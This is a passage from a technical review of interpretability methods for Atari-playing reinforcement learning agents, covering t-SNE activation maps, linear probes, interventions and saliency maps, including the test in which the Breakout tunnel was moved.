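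Zahavy and colleagues trained a DQN on each game, let it play, and recorded 512 activations at each of 120,000 moments. They reduced the 512 values to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then to two or three with t-SNE. A companion paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* by Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), gives the t-SNE perplexity as 30. The researchers coloured the points by the network's value estimate or by hand-coded features, such as the ball's position or the oxygen level. Clicking on a point showed the game screen at that moment and a saliency map.

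The reduction to 50 numbers can hide a feature that shifts the activations only slightly, even if that feature determines which of two nearly tied actions the agent chooses.

### Digging a tunnel in *Breakout*

In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores by destroying them. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks with little risk of being lost.

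In Breakout, the agent dug its tunnel on the left, and this phase took up three clusters on the map. The clusters differed in whether the ball was heading for the tunnel, on the right, or bouncing back after a hit. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was open. The predicted value rose as fewer bricks blocked the way and peaked when the ball could get through. Play then moved to another set of clusters, which differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks. Zahavy and colleagues describe the digging phase as an option, which in reinforcement learning is a skill that lasts many steps and has its own conditions for starting and stopping.

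A bug in the emulator sometimes let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. These moments formed their own cluster, with values as high as those after a completed tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had learned about the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. The high values make sense, since a ball above the wall earns rewards however it got there. But the ball's position is visible in the pixels, so a network that assigned high values whenever the ball was above the bricks would produce the same result without encoding tunnels. A later section describes an experiment that tested claims about the tunnel by changing the bricks.

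Colouring the *Breakout* map by time showed that the agent often got stuck when only a few bricks were left. The ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them, and the agent kept returning to the same states.

### Divers and oxygen in *Seaquest*

A *Seaquest* player earns points immediately for shooting enemies, but earns points for divers only after collecting six and bringing them to the surface. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. It never collected more than two divers or visited the bottom third of the screen.

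The map separated moments by whether oxygen was high or low and whether a diver was aboard. Predicted value closely followed the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies. It was no higher when a diver was available or aboard, or when the submarine was about to refill its air. In the saliency maps, only some divers affected the value estimate. The agent sometimes shot at divers, and Zahavy and colleagues concluded that it had not understood what collecting one means.

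The agent behaved differently when it had a diver aboard. It kept shooting until its oxygen was critically low and then surfaced to refill. Without a diver, it rose towards the surface as its oxygen fell but avoided surfacing, which would have cost a life. The hidden layer therefore distinguished the two situations, and this difference probably affected how the network ranked actions, even though having a diver did not visibly raise the state value.

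The flat value may be correct in ignoring the rescue bonus. The bonus is delayed and clipped, and an agent that never carries more than two divers never receives it, so an accurate forecast of that agent's rewards would leave it out. But when oxygen has almost run out, having a diver aboard lets the agent refill and go on scoring, so the correct value should be higher with a diver than without. The colours on the map can't show whether the network's estimate was higher with a diver, because low oxygen lowers the value at the same time. Testing this would require comparing screens with the same oxygen and enemies, with and without a diver.

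*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a search for *Seaquest* screens that could lead to either a high reward or a low score for an agent trained with ACKTR, an actor-critic algorithm. The resulting images showed low oxygen or nearby enemies.

### The bonus box in *Pac-Man*

In the version of *Pac-Man* that Zahavy and colleagues used, ordinary bricks are worth 1 point each, the four bonus bricks in the corners are worth 5 each, and an occasional bonus box is worth 100. Reward clipping makes each of these rewards 1.

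The clusters followed the number of bricks left, and moments within a cluster shared a brick pattern and player location. The agent collected the corner bricks at very regular times and always in much the same order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. Moments when the bonus box was visible formed their own clusters, so the hidden layer represented something correlated with the box, but the network gave these moments lower values.

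Zahavy and colleagues changed their explanation for this without changing the map. In their conference submission, they wrote that the agent had not yet learned the right value function. A reviewer asked whether the rewards were clipped, and the published version gives clipping as the cause. Clipping explains why the box is worth no more than a brick, but not why the value is lower than usual when the box appears, since a reachable box still adds a reward of up to 1. Something else about those moments must account for the lower value, perhaps how many bricks remained nearby.

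At the start of a game there are no earlier frames, so the algorithm fills in blank ones. These opening moments appeared in isolated areas of the maps, and Zahavy and colleagues say that the network predicted the wrong values for them. A reviewer asked how they could tell. The paper does not compare the predictions with the rewards that followed, which would have answered the question. Zahavy and colleagues suggested repeating the first frame instead, but did not test this. They also suggested hiding the score from the network, because their saliency maps highlighted the score display (discussed in a later section).

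### Turning clusters into a small decision process

Reading the maps by eye was slow, and Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the first study had no quantitative evidence for its claims about skills. The extended work therefore built a simplified model of each agent's play. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions and rewards, and the probabilities of moving between states. The semi-aggregated version replaces the 120,000 recorded states with 15 to 25 clusters, and single actions with skills, each of which takes the agent from one cluster to another.

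To form the clusters, Zahavy and colleagues described each moment by three numbers, its two map coordinates and the network's value estimate. They used a variant of k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. In their variant, the moments just before and after a point also had to lie near the centre. From the recordings, they then estimated how long each skill lasts, how much discounted reward it earns and which cluster comes next. The value of each cluster follows from the Bellman equation:

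$$v = r + \gamma^k P v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = (I - \gamma^k P)^{-1} r$$

Here $r$ is the reward earned before leaving a cluster, $k$ is the number of decisions this takes, and $P$ contains the probabilities of moving to each of the other clusters. The paper prints a plus sign in the second formula, but the Bellman equation requires a minus. Suppose that digging a tunnel earns a discounted reward of 2 over 50 decisions and always leads to a cluster with a value of 10. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the digging cluster has a value of $2 + 0.99^{50} \times 10$, or about 8.05.

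The researchers checked the fit in several ways:

- They compared the model's values with the DQN's average estimate in each cluster, and the two were very similar.
- In most clusters, games in which the agent more often made the move that the model rated best also earned more reward.
- The model's preferred moves resembled the agent's moves in its best games more than those in its worst.
- They built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none outscored the chosen model.

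Some of these checks are easy to pass. The clustering used the DQN's value estimates, and its results were then compared with those same estimates rather than with the rewards the agent earned. Random clusters are also formed without regard to the order of play, so even dividing each game into early, middle and late stretches should do better.

In a more practical test, Zahavy and colleagues used the model to detect games that were going badly. They built it from 100 games and applied it to 60 others, stopping a game once its moves looked more like those of low-scoring games than high-scoring ones. The games they left running had a higher average reward than the full set, by 36 percent in *Breakout*, 20 percent in *Seaquest* and 4.7 percent in *Pac-Man*. Nobody took over the stopped games, so these figures measure how well the model detected bad games, not any improvement in play.

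A good fit supports the claim that play falls into phases and that the hidden layer differs between them. It is not evidence that the network contains the model, because the researchers estimated the model's transitions and rewards from recordings of play and took only activations and value estimates from the network. Baram and colleagues call the model an approximation and do not claim that the current cluster is enough to predict the next one (the Markov property).

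### From clusters to concepts

Inferring from a cluster that the network has a concept, such as "tunnel" or "diver aboard", requires trusting the map. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that use such maps, along with earlier tests of the methods. They judge t-SNE suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but not for judging how far apart clusters are, how cleanly they separate or how dense they are. Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* shows that t-SNE can produce clumps from random noise if the perplexity is very low.

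Bergam and colleagues proved that one can't tell from a t-SNE map how strongly the original data were clustered. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ multiplies the numerator and denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. Suppose points in the same cluster are at distance 1 and points in different clusters at distance 3. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes these distances to about 31.64 and 31.76, which are almost equal, yet t-SNE produces the same map. Wide gaps on the map of the Atari activations are therefore not evidence that the activations were well separated. The proof doesn't imply that they were poorly separated either, because data with such nearly equal distances may need nearly as many dimensions as there are points.

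Repeating the procedure helps only partly. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the maps are very stable even though they fit noise. The finding that similar moments group together in the Atari maps is fairly safe, but claims about a hierarchy of clusters are less safe because they depend on how the groups are arranged relative to each other. The semi-aggregated model has the same weakness, since its clusters depend on distances on the map.

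A larger problem is that the clusters may partly reflect when each screen occurred in the game. Consecutive screens differ by only a few pixels, so even an untrained network would probably give them similar activations. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, note that the recorded states are highly correlated for this reason. Atari games are also deterministic, and the agents took few random actions, so they played much the same game many times. In *Pac-Man*, the player's location, the bricks left and the time elapsed all changed together. A cluster that Zahavy and colleagues labelled as heading for the bottom-left bonus brick could just as well be labelled as the opening seconds. Their clustering method also favoured groups that are compact in time, which partly explains why they found such groups. Comparing their maps with maps of the raw pixels, or of an untrained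 network's activations, would show how much of the structure came from training.

The labels also came from people, since researchers could colour the map only by features they had thought to program. One reviewer of the paper by Zahavy and colleagues observed that related states were often spread over several clusters. A cluster of moments with a diver aboard is evidence only that the diver can be decoded during ordinary play. Learning more than that requires changing the game.

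### Stored keys and an extra pellet

Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, did change the game, after first building clusters into the network itself. Their i-DQN (interpretable DQN) converts the screen into a list of 256 numbers, $h(s)$. For each action $a$, it stores 20 keys $h_i^a$, which are lists of the same length, and each key has a fixed value $v_i$ between -25 and 25. The Q-value is an average of these fixed values, weighted by how well each key matches the screen:

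$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i^a(s)\, v_i, \qquad w_i^a(s) = \frac{\exp(h(s)\cdot h_i^a)}{\sum_j \exp(h(s)\cdot h_j^a)}$$

Training adjusts the keys but not their values, so a key for moving right with a value of 25 comes to resemble screens on which the network predicts a return of 25 for moving right. Annasamy and Sycara also trained a decoder to reconstruct screens from $h(s)$, which let them turn a key into a picture. On t-SNE maps, the i-DQN's hidden states formed clear clusters around the keys, but those of an ordinary double DQN did not separate easily. The clarity of the clusters therefore depends partly on the network's design.

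For *Ms. Pac-Man*, the decoded keys showed yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the network had memorized positions of Pac-Man and the action that went with each. To test the decoded keys, they chose actions by comparing the current screen with them. These choices matched the agent's about 31 percent of the time at best, against 11 percent for random choice among nine actions. Random choice is too low a baseline, because three actions made up nearly 65 percent of the agent's moves, and always choosing the most common one would match more than a fifth of the time. The decoded keys therefore explain only a small part of the agent's choices.

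Changing the game gave better evidence. Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet right beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent continued along the route without collecting it, and its weights were concentrated on a few keys, as in training. In *Space Invaders*, the agent had learned to clear a triangular formation by shooting from the far left. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent shot from the left again and failed to clear the ships. They concluded that the network had learned shallow features of familiar situations instead of general relationships, such as the one between Pac-Man and a pellet.

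These were a few handmade examples, from agents trained on 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual amount for Atari. The i-DQN in the extra-pellet example was trained on unclipped rewards, and a pellet is worth 10 points, so the correct value of many screens is above 25, the most the network can output. An extra pellet can't raise an estimate that is already at the limit. The limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Annasamy and Sycara give a similar example for a double DQN, which has no such limit. An agent can also pass by a pellet because its network represents the pellet but still assigns the old route a higher value. Comparing the activations with and without the pellet would distinguish this from a failure to represent it at all.

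## Linear probes for game variables in Atari agents

The t-SNE maps of a DQN's hidden layer show which screens produce similar activations, but people have to guess what those screens have in common. A linear probe tests for a specific variable, such as the ball's height, by measuring how well a simple classifier can predict it from the activations. The main Atari results come from agents trained with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm. On average, probes predicted game variables less well from these agents' activations than from those of an untrained network. Nobody seems to have published the same test for a standard DQN.

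### How a probe is trained and scored

The researcher freezes the agent's weights, runs many frames through the network, and records the activations $h$ along with the variable's true value $v$ in each frame. The probe then assigns a probability to every possible value $k$:

$$P(v=k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

Training adjusts only the probe's parameters $w_k$ and $b_k$. The probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so a high score on new frames means that the activations contain the variable in a simple form.

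The usual score is F1, which combines precision (how often the probe is right when it predicts a value) and recall (how many of the frames with that value it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a player has three lives left in 60 percent of frames, a probe that always predicts three has an accuracy of 60 percent. Its F1 is 0.75 for the value three and zero for every other value, so its average F1 is well below 0.6. Average F1 therefore gives less credit than accuracy for guessing the most common value.

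F1 also doesn't measure how far off a wrong prediction is, so a probe that places the ball one pixel too high scores no better than one that places it at the wrong end of the screen. *Learning Task-Independent Game State Representations from Unlabeled Images* (2022) used linear regression instead, where the error depends on the distance between the predicted and true values.

Interpreting a probe's score requires baselines. Always guessing the most common value gives a floor, and training a whole network on the correct labels gives an approximate ceiling. Probing a network with random weights shows how much a probe can recover before the network has learned anything.

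Random networks do well on Atari because the screen already displays most of the variables. Random filters mix the pixels but preserve much of the information. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. In *Pong*, with some randomness added to the controls, two of three such agents won by more than 18 points on average, out of a possible 21. Reading the ball's position from a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training caused the network to encode it.

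### The annotated Atari memory benchmark

An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, in which the game's program keeps object positions, scores and timers. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used annotated copies of the games' code to find out which byte holds which variable. Their benchmark labels 308 variables in 22 games, in five categories:

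- the position of the player's character
- the positions of small objects, such as balls and missiles
- the positions of other objects, including enemies
- scores, clocks, lives and other displays
- miscellaneous variables, such as whether each brick in *Breakout* is still there

Each variable is one byte, so the probe predicts one of 256 values. Anand and colleagues trained each probe on 35,000 frames, used 5,000 more to decide when to stop training, and tested it on another 10,000. They left out variables that hardly changed and made sure no test frame also appeared in the training set.

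The benchmark was built mainly to compare networks that learn from images without rewards, but an appendix also reports probes of PPO agents trained for 50 million frames. The probes read the layer from which both the actor and the critic compute their outputs. All the F1 scores in the table come from frames of the PPO agents' own play.

| Game | Agent's average score | Commonest value | Untrained network | PPO agent | Network trained on labels |
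|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| *Tennis* | -4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Mean of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

Probes scored lower on the PPO agents than on the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, the same in *Asteroids*, and higher only in *Tennis*. Probe scores did not follow playing skill in the three games shown. The *Pong* agent won every point, yet the probe scored slightly lower on it than on random weights. The *Tennis* agent lost on average but had the highest probe score of all the agents. Its score was also higher than that of the network trained on labels, which was supposed to be the ceiling, so that network can't have learned everything a linear probe could read.

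In *Montezuma's Revenge*, players must cross several obstacles before they score, and the agent earned no points. If an agent never finds a reward, a critic can predict its return perfectly by outputting zero for every screen. That objective doesn't require the network to preserve the information that random filters let through, which may be why the probe did no better than guessing. Lack of reward can't explain the low score in *Boxing*, though. The agent averaged 93 points there, but the probe's F1 was 0.12 on its network, against 0.30 on the untrained one.

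Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and call for thorough investigation with other policies and models. They don't break the PPO scores down by category, so it's unclear whether the agents' activations represented the score display more clearly than the enemies. The average could hide a large difference, because even in the untrained network the probes scored 0.44 on displays and only 0.13 on small objects.

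### The clock in *Boxing*

The benchmark also shows how a training objective can favour an easy cue. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise which frames belong together, for example by picking the true next frame from a set that also contains frames from other moments. *Boxing* displays a clock that counts down the round, and a network that encodes the clock can match frames almost perfectly without encoding anything about the boxers.

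On frames of random play from Boxing, two of the contrastive methods that Anand and colleagues compared captured the clock much better than the boxers' positions. Contrastive predictive coding had an F1 of 0.79 for the clock but between 0.04 and 0.19 for the boxers' coordinates. A method that compared only whole frames scored 0.81 on the clock and at most 0.17 on the coordinates. Their own method, ST-DIM, also has to match small patches of the screen, most of which don't contain the clock. It scored 0.92 on the clock and between 0.37 and 0.56 on the coordinates. A network trained to predict the pixels of the next frame did about as well as ST-DIM on the coordinates but scored only 0.27 on the clock, which takes up few pixels.

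None of these networks learned from reward, so the result isn't evidence that a value network would represent the boxers poorly. It does show that a correct, clearly visible cue can be enough to meet the training objective while carrying no information about most of the game. The clock matters for a different reason in reward prediction, because the time left limits how many more punches can land. Later sections describe experiments that change clocks and displayed scores to test whether agents depend on them.

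### What exists for value-based agents

Little comparable evidence exists for DQNs and their descendants, but the materials for a test have been available since 2018. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) released trained agents for 55 games, including DQN and two of its descendants, Rainbow and Ape-X. For each agent, it stores 2,500 steps of play with the screens, the game's memory and the hidden activations. Training probes on 35,000 frames would require more data, which anyone can collect by running the agents for longer.

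Such and colleagues found a unit in the third convolutional layer of an Ape-X agent that responded to submarines in *Seaquest*, and confirmed that the image patches that activated it most contained submarines. This is evidence that the network had some kind of submarine detector. But the strongest responses don't show how often the unit misses submarines or responds weakly to something else. A probe's recall and precision would measure this, but Such and colleagues did not report probes for game variables.

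Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, came closer to probing a DQN for game variables. They recorded people playing *Pong* in a brain scanner and ran the same frames through a separately trained DQN. They hand-labelled the positions of both paddles and the position and velocity of the ball, then checked whether pairs of frames that differed more in these labels also differed more in the network's activations. The correlation was 0.53 in the last convolutional layer and 0.55 in the final hidden layer, but only 0.058 for the raw pixels.

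Trained DQN layers therefore seem to arrange *Pong* screens partly by where the objects are. The correlation covers all the labels together, so it doesn't show whether the network encoded any particular one, such as the opponent's paddle. Cross and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the DQN's activations, to predict whether the human player moved left or right rather than where objects were. The classifiers were correct 75 percent of the time in *Pong* and 84 percent in *Enduro*, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

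In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) measured more general properties of DQN features. They trained agents to reach one goal in a small maze, froze the features and trained a new value function on top of them for each of 173 goals. No set of features led to faster learning than starting from scratch when the new value function was linear, but many did when it was a small nonlinear network. A DQN's features can therefore contain useful information that a linear readout can't exploit.

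They also tested Rainbow on *Freeway*, *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*. Features learned in one version of a game helped an agent learn other versions, while frozen random features generally prevented it from learning at all. A probe can recover game variables well from an untrained network even when the network's features are a poor basis for learning to play. Norton's *Pong* agents don't contradict these results, because only their convolutional layers stayed random and they trained for far longer.

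Newer work is mostly about other systems or questions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes to look for concepts tied to an agent's own future behaviour in the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (2026) compared three DQN variants with brain activity during arcade games.

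### Why a probe might score badly

A low score can mean that the variable is absent from the activations, or that it is present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either may happen because the agent never needed the variable to earn reward.

When a linear probe fails to recover a variable, a nonlinear probe can help show whether the variable is absent or encoded in a more complex way. In one layer of a game-simulating network that Zhang studied, a linear probe for the ball's position in *Breakout* had an R² of -0.27, which is worse than always guessing the average position. A small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar gap for language-model agents in grid worlds, where linear probes recovered maps of the grid with only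 39 percent accuracy and did worse than nonlinear ones. Anand and colleagues used only linear probes, so their PPO agents may have encoded more than those probes detected.

A more flexible probe may compute the variable itself, however, so comparing the results with those from an untrained network is even more important. This comparison is most informative when the input doesn't show the variable directly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a network that receives only a list of moves in the board game Othello, not the board. Nonlinear probes recovered the state of each square with an error of about 2 percent, and similar probes failed on an untrained network, so the trained network must have learned to compute the board from the moves. The ball in *Breakout* is already visible on the screen, so a successful probe for it supports a weaker conclusion.

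An agent might play *Pong* well without encoding the labelled variables. To meet the ball, it needs a measure of how far its paddle is above or below the point where the ball will arrive. Suppose a hidden unit encodes only this difference. A value of 10 fits a paddle at 50 and a target at 60, but also a paddle at 140 and a target at 150. No probe could recover either position from that unit, although its value is enough to choose the right direction.

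Measurements by Wang, Miahi and colleagues suggest that value learning can discard information in this way. Their diversity score is high when screens with similar values still have different activations. It was low to medium for DQNs with the standard type of hidden unit, and medium for Rainbow on Atari. If two screens have the same value and almost the same activations, a probe can hardly tell them apart, however different they look. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) avoids penalizing features for leaving out such differences by using probes that predict the reward in a state and the action an expert would take there.

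In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) separated these explanations using PPO and A2C agents in small artificial tasks. In each task, a sequence of symbols moves a hidden machine from state to state. The agent chooses about half the symbols and earns a reward only if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the simplest case, the agent must make the number of 1s in the sequence even. It sees every symbol but never the machine's state, so it must track the state itself.

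Networks of the same design could learn the states almost perfectly from labels. When trained with PPO on reward alone, they fell below the threshold for recovering the state in 106 of 153 tasks. Nonlinear probes changed this result in only three of the 106, so a complex encoding was rarely the explanation. The agents earned at least 85 percent of the best possible reward in only two of the 106, so they usually needed the state they had failed to learn. Atari differs because much of the relevant state is visible, and the perfect *Pong* agent clearly had the information it needed.

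### From decodable to used

A successful probe leaves open whether the variable affects the agent's choices. In a standard DQN, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the 512 hidden units:

$$Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a$$

Suppose a variable shifts the activations along a direction $u$. A shift of size $\alpha$ changes the Q-value of action $a$ by $\alpha\, w_a \cdot u$, where $w_a$ contains the output weights for action $a$. If $u$ is orthogonal to the weights of every action, the shift changes no Q-value, so a probe could perfectly read a variable that has no effect on the Q-values through this layer. With 18 actions, the directions that have no effect on any output form a subspace of at least 494 of the 512 dimensions.

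If $w_a \cdot u$ is the same nonzero number for every action, the variable changes only the state value and not the greedy action.

A researcher can test directly whether a probe's direction affects the Q-values by shifting the activations $h$ along it while leaving the screen unchanged. For *Seaquest*, one could train a probe for whether a diver is aboard, shift the activations towards "diver aboard" on a screen with low oxygen, and check whether the Q-value of moving up rises relative to the others. In the last hidden layer, multiplying the shift by the output weights gives the change in each Q-value. For earlier layers, the researcher has to run the rest of the network, because its nonlinear steps can amplify or cancel the shift.

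Allchin ran an intervention of this kind on five PPO agents trained on the same task with different random seeds. Probes could decode the state from the agents' activations, but the agents played far from optimally. Shifting the activations from one state to another changed the preferred action to the one that suited the new state in 4 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 4 to 7 percent for random shifts of the same size. Only three of the agents were more sensitive to the probe's direction than to a random one. Being able to decode the state therefore did not establish whether an agent used it, even when the task and algorithm stayed the same.

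The random shifts are an important control because a large enough shift in almost any direction will disturb a network's output. The location of the shift also matters. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of puzzle-solving networks, found that probes could decode task variables from both of a network's internal states, but interventions showed that the two states had different roles.

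An intervention can show that a network uses a direction in its activations without showing what that direction represents. In the imaginary shooting game described earlier, a probe for enemies may have found the direction for the score counter. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control networks, therefore adds a test between decoding and intervention. The researcher changes the input so that the variable takes a new value, then applies the original probe without retraining it. In the shooting game, the researcher would remove enemies and leave the counter unchanged. If the probe's estimate stayed the same, it did not depend on the enemies.

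## The Breakout tunnel: what saliency maps measure and how a claim was tested

Agents that play *Breakout* well often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and several researchers have concluded, partly from saliency maps, that the agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this claim in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* by moving the tunnel, and found that its saliency depended on its position in the wall. That result is hard to reconcile with a general habit of aiming at tunnels.

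### Three ways to make a saliency map

To make a saliency map, a researcher changes the input and records how much the output changes. Gradient saliency, also called Jacobian saliency, uses the smallest possible change. It measures how fast an output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s=s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the current screen. Close to $s_0$, the Q-value is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, and the map shows the weights. The method is fast because one backward pass through the network gives all the weights. Wang and colleagues used it for their maps of *Enduro*.

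Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to interpret. They suggested that following a gradient tends to lead to images unlike any real screen. Their alternative, perturbation saliency, blurs one small area at a time:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + \mathrm{blur}(I) \odot M, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I) - V(I')\right)^2$$

$I$ is the original frame, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it, so the frame stays sharp everywhere else. Greydanus and colleagues centred the blur on every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 positions for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. They chose a blur because covering an area with a grey square would add new edges.

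Object saliency removes whole objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, located the objects in *Ms. Pac-Man* by matching small template pictures against the screen. They then painted over one object at a time in the background colour and measured the change in the Q-value of the chosen action:

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

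Here $s_o$ is the screen without the object. $w$ is positive if the object raises the network's estimate and negative if it lowers it. Blur saliency loses the sign because it squares the difference. Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, subtracts in the opposite order, so the signs there have the opposite meaning.

A small example shows how much the methods can disagree. Suppose the Q-value for moving left is $4 + \min(1, 3x)$, where $x$ is the brightness of a single pixel. The ball is on that pixel, so $x$ is 1 and the Q-value is 5.

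- **Gradient:** Dimming the ball slightly leaves the Q-value at 5, so the saliency is 0.
- **Blur:** Blurring spreads the ball's brightness over the neighbouring pixels. If $x$ falls to 0.2, the Q-value falls to 4.6, and the saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4^2$, or 0.08.
- **Object:** Painting over the ball lowers $x$ to 0 and the Q-value to 4, so the saliency is 1.

Judging by the gradient map, the ball would seem not to matter, even though the Q-value is a full point higher with the ball than without it. Different kinds of map also give conflicting results for real networks. Sundar made several kinds for the same *Ms. Pac-Man* frame and the same trained DQN, and judged that they led to very different interpretations of the agent's choice.

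An object can also have low saliency because the network gets information about it from another source. Greydanus and colleagues studied agents trained with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm. The agents' networks had a memory of earlier frames, but the researchers blurred only the newest frame. As the ball approached the agent in *Pong*, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability by carrying out a precise series of actions. But an agent that was tracking the ball closely could have produced the same map if its memory contained the ball's path from earlier frames.

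### The state value, one action or the whole policy

A map also depends on which output the researcher measures. A map of the state value $V(s)$ shows what affects the network's forecast of reward. A map of one action's Q-value shows what affects the forecast for that action, which includes everything that raises or lowers all the forecasts together. A map of the policy is meant to show what affects the choice between actions. For the actor, Greydanus and colleagues used

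$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I')\right\|^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of the actor's raw outputs, before the network converts them into probabilities. They used raw outputs because these gave sharper maps. The drawback is that adding 2 to every raw output leaves the probabilities unchanged but still counts as saliency.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it makes White's position much worse, so the queen is salient in maps of both the state value and the Q-value of the bishop move.

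Their method, SARFA, converts the Q-values into probabilities and combines two quantities. One is $\Delta p$, the fall in the chosen action's probability when a feature is removed. The other is $K = 1/(1+D)$, where $D$ measures how much the removal changes the other actions relative to one another. The saliency is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The table shows three of these measures for the agent from the first section, whose Q-values are 5.0 for moving left, 5.2 for staying put and 5.5 for firing. Painting over some scenery lowers every Q-value by 2. Painting over a target lowers the value of firing by 0.4, and painting over a mine on the left raises the value of moving left by 0.6.

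| Object removed | State-value saliency | Object saliency for "fire" | SARFA for "fire" | New greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | 2 | 2 | 0 | Fire |
| Target | 0.045 | 0.4 | 0.17 | Stay |
| Mine | 0.005 | 0 | 0.14 | Left |

The scenery has the highest saliency on the two older measures, but it is the only object whose removal leaves the action unchanged. The mine has no effect on the Q-value of firing, yet the agent fires only because the mine is there. SARFA detects both objects that matter, although it lowers the mine's score slightly because the mine affects another action. Puri and colleagues intend this, because they consider a piece irrelevant to the chosen move if it only makes other moves worse. However, an object's effect on other moves is relevant to explaining why the agent didn't move left.

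### Moving the tunnel

In 2015, DeepMind researchers suggested that a DQN learns to dig tunnels in *Breakout*. Greydanus and colleagues looked for this behavior in the saliency maps of an A3C agent. At first, the critic's map showed little response to the wall. Twenty frames later, the far left of the wall became salient and remained so for the next 70 frames. They described the agent as switching into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

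Even taken at face value, these maps are weak evidence that the agent aims for the tunnel. The tunnel appeared in the critic's map, while the actor's map highlighted the ball and the paddle. The critic could have learned that a gap in the wall leads to a high return even if the actor never steered the ball towards one.

Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if an agent has learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it is. They trained agents with A2C, another actor-critic algorithm, using the same convolutional design as the 2015 DQN. To move the tunnel, they used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets researchers pause play, change the position of any object and resume. The original Atari emulator doesn't allow this.

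They started from a frame in which the tunnel was highly salient and changed it in several ways:

- When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right.
- The paddle was on the right in this frame, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left and repeated the shifts. The saliency still varied with position.
- When they mirrored only the bricks, the pattern around the tunnel changed.
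- When they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, the pattern changed again, although the positions of the objects relative to one another were the same as before.

They concluded that neither the presence of the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explained the original saliency. In ordinary play, the agent makes its tunnels in much the same place, so the maps could not separate the effect of a tunnel from that of its location.

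The experiment rules out the claim that this agent treats all tunnels alike. It leaves open whether the agent aims at a tunnel in one familiar place. It also doesn't show that the critic's estimates were wrong, because a critic predicts the return of the agent's own play. If an agent nearly always sends the ball to the right, a tunnel on the right is worth more to it than one on the left, and an accurate critic would respond more strongly to the one on the right.

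### Testing the aim itself

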